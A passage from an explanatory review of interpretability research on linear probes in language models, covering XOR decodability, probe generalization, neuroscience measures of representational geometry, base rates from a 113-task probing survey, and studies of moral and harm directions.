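(Newgas's own formula has B1 and B2 swapped, which gives the second feature instead of the first.) So a network trained only to compute ANDs also makes XORs decodable. Newgas got a similar pattern of readout weights with the first layer frozen at random values. That seems to conflict with the shuffled LLaMA result, but a single wide layer that receives clean, sparse features is a much easier setting than a deep network with scrambled weights. Both explanations remain possible for real models.

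### Why probes generalize anyway

Marks pointed out that if XORs were as prominent as the features themselves, probes should hardly ever generalize. Suppose a researcher trains a moral probe only on sentences about home life. In those sentences, "moral" and "moral XOR about work" have the same value, so the probe would rely on both directions equally. In sentences about work, the two have opposite values, so the directions would cancel and accuracy would fall to 50 percent.

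Real probes often do better than this. Marks's truth probe was trained on "Alice" statements and worked well on "Bob" statements, although a probe trained on unnegated statements worked less well on negated ones.

The likely reason is that activations vary less along XOR directions than along those of basic features. Suppose they vary s times as much along the XOR direction as along the basic feature's. A linear probe that separates the training sentences by the widest margin then gives them scores proportional to 1 + s², and gives the new sentences scores proportional to 1 − s². At s = 1 the new scores are zero. At s = 1/2 the scores fall only from 1.25 to 0.75, so without noise the probe still classifies every sentence correctly. Marks's data are consistent with this explanation. The word "not" and the name lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation, while their XOR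 became visible only from about the sixth onward.

The toy network's weights follow the same pattern. The weight vector for the first feature has a length of √(4² + (8/3)² + 4² + (8/3)²), or about 6.8, and the one for the XOR has a length of about 16.3, 2.4 times as large. The usual penalty on a probe grows with the squared length, so the penalty for the XOR is nearly six times as large. Newgas concluded that regularized probes will tend to favor the basic feature, though the preference can reverse for some networks if the penalty uses absolute values instead of squares.

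We can check this on the table above by training a probe for the first feature on only the two rows where the second feature is off. The widest-gap direction is the difference between those rows, (0.10, 0.10, −0.05, −0.05). The rows score 0.005 and 0.030 along it, so the threshold is their midpoint, 0.0175. The two held-out rows score 0.0075 with the first feature off and 0.025 with it on. Both are on the correct side, but the gap between them is 30 percent narrower than the gap between the training rows, which leaves less room for noise.

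### Two measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have dealt with the same problem in brain recordings, where a linear decoder can often read out far more than an animal needs. Two of their measures distinguish variables that are merely decodable from those that have a consistent direction. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) explains these measures using a red triangle, a red circle, a blue triangle and a blue circle as stimuli.

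Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all balanced labelings, which are the ways to divide the stimuli into two equal groups. Four stimuli that combine two colors with two shapes can be divided by color, by shape, or by the XOR of the two. If the brain's responses form a square, with color along one side and shape along the other, a linear decoder can read color and shape but not the XOR. If they form a tetrahedron, it can read all three.

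Cross-condition generalization tests a decoder on a condition it has not seen. The researcher trains it to tell triangles from circles using only red shapes, then tests it on blue ones. When the four responses form a square, the decoder succeeds because the step from circle to triangle is the same for both colors. If the responses lie at random positions, the decoder may separate the red shapes perfectly and still fail on the blue ones.

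Fascianelli and colleagues applied both measures to two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. The task's eight conditions can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. In the first monkey, nearly all 35 divisions were decodable while the cue was on screen, but only a few generalized across conditions. The shape of the cue generalized well. The rule the monkey had to follow was decodable, but its cross-condition score was at chance. In the second monkey, the rule generalized and the shape did not.

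Training can also reduce the number of decodable distinctions. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded neural activity from two macaques as they learned that the XOR of a color and a shape predicted a reward. Early on, color, shape and XOR were all decodable. As the animals learned, color, shape and the shape's width, which was irrelevant, became harder to decode, while the XOR stayed about as decodable as before. Average accuracy over the 35 labelings fell. It is unclear whether language models would change in the same way, since they train on a huge range of text instead of one narrow task.

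For moral labels, a researcher could write sentences in eight conditions that combine moral or neutral content, home or work settings, and past or present tense. These conditions can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the activations formed a cube with one edge direction per feature, a hyperplane could make only 7 of those splits, three by a single feature and four by kinds of majority vote among the features. An average accuracy near 100 percent across all 35 would mean that the other 28 were decodable too, so a perfect moral score would be unremarkable. If the average were much lower, a perfect moral score would at least show that the moral label was more decodable than the average grouping of the same sentences, though tense might be just as decodable.

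Cross-condition generalization would show whether a probe trained on moral and neutral sentences about home can also classify sentences about work. A high score means the moral direction does not depend on the topic. This is a stricter test than ordinary held-out accuracy, but a probe that detects a prefix like "Alice:" could also pass it.

Testing a probe on a new topic can be strict, as the invented sentences in the first section show. A probe trained on the two sentences about the woman, at (3, 1) and (1, 1), puts its threshold at 2 on the first coordinate. It correctly classifies "He robbed the banker", at (4, 2), as moral, but "He phoned the banker", at (2, 2), falls exactly on the threshold. The step from neutral to moral is (2, 0) for both topics, so the directions are parallel. The probe fails because changing the topic moves both sentences relative to the threshold.

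Researchers sometimes also report a parallelism score, which measures how parallel the directions are. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used both this score and cross-condition generalization to compare a language model's activations in sessions with and without successful inference. It used plain decoding accuracy as the baseline, to rule out that high dimensionality alone produced the structure. No study appears to have measured shattering dimensionality in a language model, for moral labels or any others.

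### Not every distinction can be decodable

An XOR can combine more than two features, and it is 1 when an odd number of them are on. A set of n features has 2ⁿ − n − 1 XORs of two or more features, which is more than a billion when n is 30.

A theorem by Jürgen Forster limits how many XORs of features a linear probe can read. If the features can occur in every combination, making all of their XORs perfectly decodable takes at least 2^(n/2) dimensions for n features, counting the probe's offset as one dimension. OLMo-2 1B, with 2,048 dimensions, therefore has too few for 23 features, and LLaMA-2-13B, with 5,120, has too few for 25. Both models surely represent far more features than that, so most multi-way XORs must be undecodable in them.

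A layer could have room for the XOR of every pair of features. A thousand features have only 499,500 pairs, and a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its neurons if few are on at once, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). Both explanations of the XOR results also predict that pairs are easier to decode than larger combinations, because interference between many features at once should be fainter and their XOR is less useful to a model. Probes have failed to recover even some meaningful distinctions, such as the legal principles described in a later section.

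Combinations of just two words can complicate a moral probe result. Whether "She helped him", "She harmed him", "She did not help him" and "She did not harm him" describe good conduct depends on the XOR of "harm" and "not", so a classifier that only adds up evidence from separate words cannot get all four right. A probe that does may be reading a representation of good conduct. But LLaMA-2-13B also makes the XOR of "Alice" and "not" decodable, so the probe could succeed even if the model had merely combined two words.

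## For which non-moral concepts have linear representations been found?

Researchers have found linear representations for most of the concepts they have tested, including truth, geography, dates, sentiment, the language of a text and whether a passage contains the phrase "living room". In the widest survey with published scores, a linear probe had high held-out accuracy on about three quarters of the distinctions but did poorly on several others.

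### Three meanings of linear representation

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses of "linear representation hypothesis". In the subspace sense, the vectors for pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" all differ in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can predict the concept from the activation, and this is the only sense for which a successful probe is evidence. In the intervention sense, adding a vector to the activation changes the concept, for example from English to French, without changing other concepts.

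At the last layer, the subspace sense implies the measurement sense. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the activation h with that token's output vector u, and the exponentials of these scores are proportional to the probabilities. Therefore

ln [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·u(queen) − h·u(king) = h·(u(queen) − u(king)).

If the differences for all such pairs are parallel, one direction predicts the odds for every pair. A trained probe can still learn a different direction, because it also uses whatever correlates with the concept. For example, Park and colleagues note that a gender probe could also pick up French if French text were disproportionately about men.

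Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it are also different kinds of object. For the invented sentences in the first section, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the probe's weight vector was (1, −1), with a cosine of 0.71. Suppose a second model stores the first coordinate at twice the size, and the layers that read it use half the weight. The mean difference becomes (4, 0), and the probe that gives the same scores becomes (0.5, −1). Their cosine falls to 0.45, although both models compute the same outputs. Real architectures allow such rescaling only at some points, for example inside attention.

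Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that whether a concept counts as linearly represented also depends on the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the concept. Their clearest example is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that had to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers kept the same board but redefined the concept as whether a piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 percent.

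### Truth, place, date and sentiment

Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple true and false statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means and which of two numbers is larger. They ran these through LLaMA-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters and plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true statements separated clearly from false ones within each set, even though this method does not use the true/false labels.

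The direction that separated true statements from false ones sometimes differed between sets of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the largest model they separated in the same direction. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for city statements was at right angles to the direction for their negations. A possible reason is that the model also represents close association, such as between Beijing and China. Association correlates with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in their negations. A probe trained on only one set of statements could therefore detect association instead of truth.

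The probe might also be detecting probable text rather than truth. The negated statements help to rule this out, because the false ones are usually more probable than the true ones. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and log probability was −0.63 for the negated city statements and −0.89 for the negated translations.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests how a truth direction can arise. In the training data used, true statements occur near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, so telling them apart helps a model predict later tokens. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorized individual facts and much later learned to separate true from false linearly. Training could produce a direction in the same way for any property that tends to persist through a text, such as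 its language, topic or tone.

The best-known results on place and date are from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023). They gave Llama-2 models the names of places and historical figures, took the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear regressions to predict coordinates or dates. Their six datasets include one of 39,585 places around the world and one of 37,539 historical figures. On held-out names, the probes reached an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) of 0.88 to 0.91. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as basic ingredients of a world model.

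Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis on these two datasets with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors. These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama-2 was clearly better, but mostly at putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Neither method ordered items well within those groups.

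Much of the remaining gap came from knowing which person or place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia entries, they matched Llama-2-7B on year of death and the smaller Pythia-2.8B on coordinates. The place and date results are therefore real, but they do not require a map or timeline inside the model. Static vectors could also be used to identify sentences that describe pain, and twelve emotions in stories written to avoid naming them, with scores similar to one another.

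Lee and colleagues list a 2023 study by Tigges and colleagues, who found a linear direction for the sentiment of movie reviews in GPT-2 small and in two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Decoding and steering both worked best in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues also noticed that models gather information about a clause at the punctuation mark that ends it. Marks and Tegmark saw the same pattern for truth, so they took their activations from the final period.

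### A survey of 113 distinctions

Separate studies of this kind cannot show how often probes succeed, since researchers tend to choose concepts they expect to find. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested a broader collection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they needed linear probes as a baseline for another method. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, including some they expected to be hard, such as telling which headlines had appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained probes on up to 1,024 examples, using the last token's activation at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and tested them on an average of 1,945 new examples.

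Their metric was AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the two classes are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.98 corresponds to an accuracy of about 93 percent.

Kantamneni and colleagues published individual scores for a random selection of 46 tasks. The median for logistic regression was 0.98, with this spread:

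| AUC | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 21 | fake news, clickbait, code written in C |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 11 | political news, answers to arithmetic problems |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 3 | song titles, US places in the Chicago time zone |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 4 | paraphrases, physical common sense, everyday morality |
| below 0.80 | 7 | hate speech, sad tweets, diseases of the digestive system |

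This is the best available base rate for moral probes. When someone has built a dataset for a distinction, probes usually reach an AUC of at least 0.95 (32 of 46 tasks), so such a result needs no special explanation. The base rate does not cover the many distinctions for which nobody has built a dataset. Some tasks are also very easy, including seven that only require detecting whether a phrase such as "living room" or "credit card" occurs in the text, but the median AUC without those seven is still 0.98.

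The selection includes one moral task, from the ETHICS benchmark, in which the probe judges short descriptions of everyday conduct. The probe's AUC was 0.833, the eighth lowest of the 46, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 75 percent. In a related task on text from the same source, a single feature of the model's activations distinguished short descriptions from long ones with an AUC of 1.000. At least in this dataset, right and wrong were much harder to decode than text length.

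A probe can score low for reasons other than the model lacking the concept. The probe may be reading the wrong token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used a probe that weighs all the tokens, AUC rose from 0.722 to 0.812 for hate speech and from 0.780 to 0.872 for whether a New York City place is in Manhattan. The labels can also be wrong. On a standard test of grammaticality, the majority vote of three large language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. The dataset can matter as much as the concept. A probe for politicians scored 0.750 on a list of historical figures and 0.981 on a set built from Wikidata.

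High probe scores can also be misleading. A probe separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.975, but in that dataset the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. When the researchers applied the probe to millions of tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. On a second task, identifying questions about causes, a single feature that detects questions beginning with "Why" reached 0.947.

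### Why linear structure is common

Much of the computation in a language model begins with a linear step. The output layer scores tokens with dot products, attention multiplies activations by matrices, and each neuron in a feed-forward block computes a weighted sum before applying a nonlinear function. If a feature lies along a direction, the next layer can pick it out in one linear step, which makes this form useful to the model and also lets a linear probe read the feature.

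*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) turns this into a theorem. If a model communicates a feature through a linear map, the relevant part of the activation must lie in the same subspace in every context. The definition of a communicated feature already requires that a linear map can recover it, so the theorem describes the geometry of linearly decodable features but does not establish which features are linearly decodable.

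Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear network. The model gave the right answer about 95 percent of the time, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations was right only about 20 percent of the time. That is still above chance, which is about 1 percent, so the activations contained some linear information. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer therefore permits alternatives to the linear structure that a linear layer encourages.

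Saurez and colleagues also compared activations for names, such as "France", with activations for descriptions, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In most attention heads of LLaMA-3 8B, the activations for names were more similar to those for descriptions of the same thing than to those for descriptions of other things. This held in 90 percent of heads for emotions and 86 percent for cartoon characters, so a stable direction does not indicate that a concept is important.

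The output layer cannot fully explain linear representations. Lee and colleagues note that the existing theorems apply only to the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Why this happens is an open problem.

The statistics of text probably contribute to these representations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that how often two place names or dates occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in space or time. In simple word-embedding models, this is enough to produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements that linear probes can decode, and larger language models show similar patterns. In work that Lee and colleagues review, linear maps tended to work for pairs that occur together often in the training data. A linear map could recover a country's capital but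 not a company's chief executive, even though the models had learned both relations well.

### How many concepts fit in one layer?

As the first section explained, finding a direction for a concept is only weak evidence of its importance if a model has room for minor concepts too. The theory in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows how much room there is. It separates two claims that people often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the feature's value:

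h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

Linear access means that each feature also has a probe vector b whose dot product with h approximately recovers the feature's value. For the first feature,

b₁·h = z₁(b₁·a₁) + z₂(b₁·a₂) + … + z_m(b₁·a_m).

With b₁·a₁ = 1, the first term is the value the probe should recover, and the other terms are interference. Suppose at most k features are active at once, with values no larger than 1. If each interfering dot product is below ε/k, the total error is below ε even when all the interference has the same sign.

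The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, but the largest cosine among m such directions is on the order of √(log m / d). Keeping this maximum below ε/k, for a fixed error ε, requires d to be on the order of k² log m. The paper proves that this many dimensions suffice and that linear access requires nearly as many. With nonlinear decoding, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, so linear access is a considerably stronger condition than linear representation.

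With a million features (m) and ten active at a time (k), linear decoding needs about k² ln m = 100 × 13.8, or roughly 1,400 dimensions, compared with about 115 for nonlinear decoding. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because both formulas leave out a constant. For random directions and a worst-case error of one half, a standard estimate of the linear constant is 16, which raises the linear requirement to about 22,000 dimensions. In typical text, however, interference from different features would partly cancel, so fewer dimensions might be enough.

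The number of dimensions needed grows slowly with the total number of features. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it, while going from ten active features to twenty quadruples it. A layer with a few thousand dimensions may therefore have room for linear directions for very many concepts, including trivial ones, if few are active in any one passage.

Near-orthogonality between such directions is weak evidence too. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for more than 900 related concepts from the dictionary database WordNet and reported that the geometry of these vectors reflects the concept hierarchy. In response, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the same orthogonality and shapes appear practically everywhere, even where the theory does not predict them.

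### Circles and other exceptions

Some concepts need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year around another. Interventions on the activations showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as which day comes two days after Saturday. Engels and colleagues still consider the circle linear in a broad sense because it lies in a flat two-dimensional subspace, but no single direction puts the seven days in their cyclic order.

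A linear probe can still answer many yes-or-no questions about the days of the week. When the days lie on a circle in a plane, a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the others, but it cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest. According to Cover's formula, a line can produce 44 of the 128 possible yes-or-no labelings of seven points in a plane.

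*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* attributes the success of linear probes on times and places to "overtones", which are additional components of the curved arrangements their vectors form. If the vectors for the days also had components that went around two and three times per week, a linear probe could separate all 128 ways of assigning two labels to the seven days. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even if the concept is not represented as a single direction, and the same could be true of a moral concept.

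The review by Lee and colleagues includes other exceptions. For example, several models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding, and researchers found no common direction in LLaMA-2 7B for the relation between a thing and its parts. These counterexamples to the strong version of the hypothesis are a minority of the published results.

### Scores for comparison

The table below gives reference points for moral probe results. The measures are not interchangeable. For instance, an accuracy of 83 percent is a better result than an AUC of 0.83. The sentiment score comes from the small study described in the first section and is much less precise than the scores for Gemma-2-9B.

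| Concept | Model | Measure | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false statement | LLaMA-2 13B and 70B | separation along the top two directions of variation | clear within each set | Marks and Tegmark |
| Coordinates of places, dates of historical figures | Llama-2 | R² | 0.88–0.91 | Gurnee and Tegmark, in Barenholtz |
| Othello piece: own or opponent's | Othello model | accuracy | 99% | Lee and colleagues |
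| Othello piece: black or white | Othello model | accuracy | 62–75% | Lee and colleagues |
| Sentiment | OLMo-2 1B | accuracy | 100% | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Contains "living room" | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 1.000 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Place is in the United States | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.999 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Athlete plays basketball | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.995 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
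| Title is that of a song | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.913 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Two sentences are paraphrases | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.891 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Everyday morality (ETHICS) | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.833 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Tweet expresses happiness | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.787 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Hate speech | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.722 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
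| Answer to a common-sense question is right | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.695 | Kantamneni and colleagues |
| Text is about a digestive disease | Gemma-2-9B | AUC | 0.618 | Kantamneni and colleagues |

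## What have studies of moral and harm directions found?

Researchers have found directions in language models that predict people's moral judgments well above chance. These directions correctly classify about 85 percent of everyday examples of right and wrong, which is lower than typical scores for truth, topic and many trivial distinctions. The studies also differ in what they mean by "moral" and "harmful", so a result for one meaning may not apply to another.

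A probe's labels can mark at least four things:

- The text is about morality. "The class discussed whether lying is ever justified" has a moral topic, but nobody in it does anything wrong.
- The text describes a kind of act that is usually wrong, as in "She lied to the gunman about where the children were hiding".
- The act is wrong, all things considered. Most people would say that this lie was not.
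- A model should decline the request. A chatbot should refuse to write a phishing email but may summarize the history of the slave trade, although the history contains far worse acts.

A probe that detects the word "lied" could identify moral topics and typical wrongs but still misclassify the lie to the gunman. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions, and that the harm direction lies mostly outside the subspace of the moral foundations.

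### The first moral directions

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, reported the first moral direction in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They took verbs that earlier work had identified as positive, neutral or negative, such as "love", "help", "steal" and "lie", and put them into questions like "Should I lie?". They then turned each question into a single vector and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the vectors varied most.

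This calculation used no moral labels, but the choice of verbs partly substituted for them. The top direction explained 25.6 percent of the variance, compared with an average of 14.7 percent for randomly chosen verbs. The directions from random verbs correlated only moderately with human judgments, or not at all.

A phrase's position along the direction is its moral score. Schramowski and colleagues compared these scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and 234 online participants, and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. On a scale from −1 to 1, "killing people" scored −1.0 and "killing time" scored 0.4, so the direction does more than detect the verb. But "eating meat" scored −0.6, almost as low as "stealing money" at −0.7, while the online participants gave it 0.8. "Helping old people" scored only 0.1, while the human ratings were 0.8 and 0.9. Part of the correlation could come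 from a general contrast between pleasant words, such as "love" and "help", and unpleasant ones, such as "steal" and "lie".

The paper concludes that BERT picked up moral norms from its training text. It explicitly does not claim that such models understand morality, but it suggests that giving AI systems human values may be achievable.

Much of the later work uses the ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as containing more than 130,000 examples about justice, wellbeing, duties, virtues and commonsense morality. English-speaking crowd workers labeled the examples, and the benchmark's creators kept those with a clear answer. High scores therefore show agreement with these workers on easy moral questions, not dilemmas.

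The commonsense part includes pairs of similar sentences, such as one about hiding during a game of hide-and-seek and one about hiding from a partner after cheating on her. Schramowski and colleagues found that BERT's moral direction scored the acceptable sentence higher in 84.16 percent of 966 pairs, without any training on the benchmark. The right answer depends on the reason for the act, so these pairs are a better test than a list of verbs.

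The utilitarianism part of ETHICS has about 23,000 pairs of scenarios, labeled by which one is more pleasant for the person in it. In one pair, somebody eats either a sour apple or a laundry detergent pod. Freire and colleagues ran such scenarios through text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns a text into 1,536 numbers, and kept only the first principal component. They used the labels to learn which end of this component was pleasant and where to put the threshold. This method identified the more pleasant scenario in 73.9 percent of the test pairs, compared with 74.6 percent for a BERT-large model trained with supervision on the whole dataset.

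Freire and colleagues took this as evidence that pretraining gives models some understanding of human wellbeing. There are three reasons to be cautious about the result. It is one of the best from 14 models and five prompts. The comparison model was already old, and GPT-4 later reached 88 percent on ETHICS through prompting alone. And as the paper acknowledges, a dataset built to vary in pleasantness helps PCA find pleasantness. One direction also misses much of the useful information, since the best accuracy with 300 components was higher, at 81.84 percent.

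Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, applied a similar method to more concepts, mostly in Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models. They put each scenario into a prompt that asks about the concept, collected activations and used PCA to find a direction. The prompt mattered: for pleasantness, accuracy was much lower without it. Their accuracies were:

| Concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
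| Which scenario is more pleasant (ETHICS) | 81.0% |
| Right or wrong conduct (ETHICS) | 85.0% |
| Which scenario involves more power | 72.5% |
| Which event is more probable | 92.6% |
| Which event is riskier | 90.7% |

Morality was easier to read than power and harder to read than probability or risk. These comparisons with non-moral concepts use the same method but different kinds of data. A language model wrote the pairs for probability and risk, while the ETHICS examples were filtered to make them harder.

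Zou and colleagues also used a morality direction to monitor a model's output as the model generated it. The signal rose as intended when the output raised the possibility of threatening children with a firearm. But it also rose at the words "use the gun" in harmless responses, so the direction partly detects language that often accompanies wrongdoing.

### Moral foundations in recent models

The six-foundation probes of Reblitz-Richardson separate moral sentences from neutral ones. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used a closer contrast, starting from the Moral Foundations Vignettes. These are one-sentence scenarios from psychology, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They cover violations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, plus breaches of mere social convention. A language model expanded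 each category to roughly 200 scenarios, and people rated the new moral scenarios about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale).

Yu and colleagues ran the vignettes through 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the last token. They computed a mean-difference direction for each foundation, using the breaches of convention instead of neutral sentences as the comparison class.

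Comparing moral with conventional violations removes much of the information an ordinary moral probe could use. Both sets of vignettes describe somebody behaving badly, in the same format and at similar length, and neither set had consistently higher sentiment scores. A direction that passes this test should separate moral wrongs from bad manners.

The researchers then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation. In the seven models without instruction tuning, every foundation's posts scored higher on average than non-moral posts at the best layer, but the scores overlapped heavily. The median AUC ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, those AUCs correspond to 54 to 58 percent accuracy. The best model averaged 0.661, or about 62 percent accuracy.

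Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each layer by how well it separated the same posts. In a third of Llama-3.1-8B's layers, the moral posts fell on the wrong side on average, though instruction tuning reduced this share to 4 percent. However, moving from short vignettes to Reddit posts is a demanding test, and a probe trained on Reddit posts would probably do better. A sentiment or truth direction might also lose much of its accuracy in the same move.

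Yu and colleagues conclude that the foundations are "highly separable" and that models organize them much as people do. The Reddit scores only weakly support the first claim, and the paper's comparison of the foundations counts against a strong version of the second. Moral foundations theory groups fairness with care, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. But in 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and sanctity stood apart from the rest. Loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in every model. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, loyalty and authority posts differed by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 for sanctity and authority posts.

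The finding that the directions arise in pretraining is better supported. They were present before instruction tuning, which strengthened some of them in Llama and Mistral models and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers used sparse autoencoders to see what a foundation direction consists of. These networks rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in one case 64 active features out of about 131,000. The researchers took the ten features closest in direction to each foundation and had GPT-5.1 describe the web texts that activated them most. Psychologists and computer scientists checked the descriptions.

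Some features match their foundation well. One care feature responds to graphic descriptions of suffering and responded strongly to an article about rabbits dying from parasites. Other features respond to topics loosely connected to morality. An authority feature responds to job titles containing "assistant", and a fairness feature responds to discussions of the quality of medical evidence. The search found no feature that clearly represented loyalty. At this level of detail, much of a foundation direction seems to represent subject matter that often accompanies the foundation.

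Yu and colleagues also added the directions to the models' activations while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score changed roughly in proportion to the amount added. The changes were small. At the greatest strength, a fifth of an activation's typical length, the slopes for Llama-3.1-8B imply a shift of about 0.08 points on the five-point scale before instruction tuning and 0.28 after. General knowledge scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. Steering with the ten sparse features usually had a larger effect than with the foundation direction.

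Some of these effects carried over to other questionnaires. A direction from authority toward care shifted answers about personal values the way psychologists would predict in 76 percent of cases, but it shifted answers about political ideology as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models. The directions therefore influence how models answer questions about values, at least when the questions are multiple-choice.

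### Judgments, statements and requests

Deciding whether an act is acceptable differs from recognizing that it is a moral matter. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tried to isolate the decision. Each scenario came with two questions: whether the action is acceptable under a stated social rule, and whether it is acceptable given its outcomes. Half of the correct answers were permissive and half prohibitive. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the direction for the answer was almost independent of the direction for the question's framing (rule or outcomes).

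In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for the correct answer was right on all 240 held-out questions. This is far better than the ETHICS results above, even though some of the scenarios came from ETHICS. The model's own answers matched the labels only 61 percent of the time. The model may have the right verdict available but not use it, or the probe may detect something in the wording of the scenarios and rules that correlates with the label.

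The framing probe may have relied on wording. It was perfect on the held-out questions too, but so were classifiers given only the words. On 32 questions with new phrasing, it got 19 right, well within the range expected from guessing. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to styles of moral reasoning, and leaves open whether they have internalized any. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) probes for which ethical framework a model's reasoning follows, a related property.

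In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) labeled statements as harmful or safe. They wrote pairs such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and other pairs that differ only by the word "not". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained probes with contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method from the third section.

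For each pair, they also measured how far a probe contradicts itself:

contradiction index = p(safe, yes) × p(harmful, yes) + p(safe, no) × p(harmful, no).

If the probe outputs 0.92 for the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and outputs 0.14 and 0.86 for the harmful statement, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has an index of 0.5.

The results varied greatly between models and layers. In models with at least two billion parameters, 28 percent of layers reached at least 75 percent accuracy, compared with 1.6 percent in smaller models. Even in the larger models' successful layers, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an undecided probe. Instruction-tuned models did better on average.

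As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, while the difference between negated and reworded pairs was only 0.07. They concluded that the probes depend on what "not" means. The presence of "not" alone did little to help classify statements, because about half of those in each class contained it.

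This control does not show that the probes detect harm, because CCS is designed to find truth and the harmful statements in the published examples are also false. A model that represents "Women are too emotional to lead" as false, in the same way as a wrong statement about a city, would pass the test without representing harm. A comparison with harmless false statements and harmful true ones could show whether the probes detect harm or falsehood.

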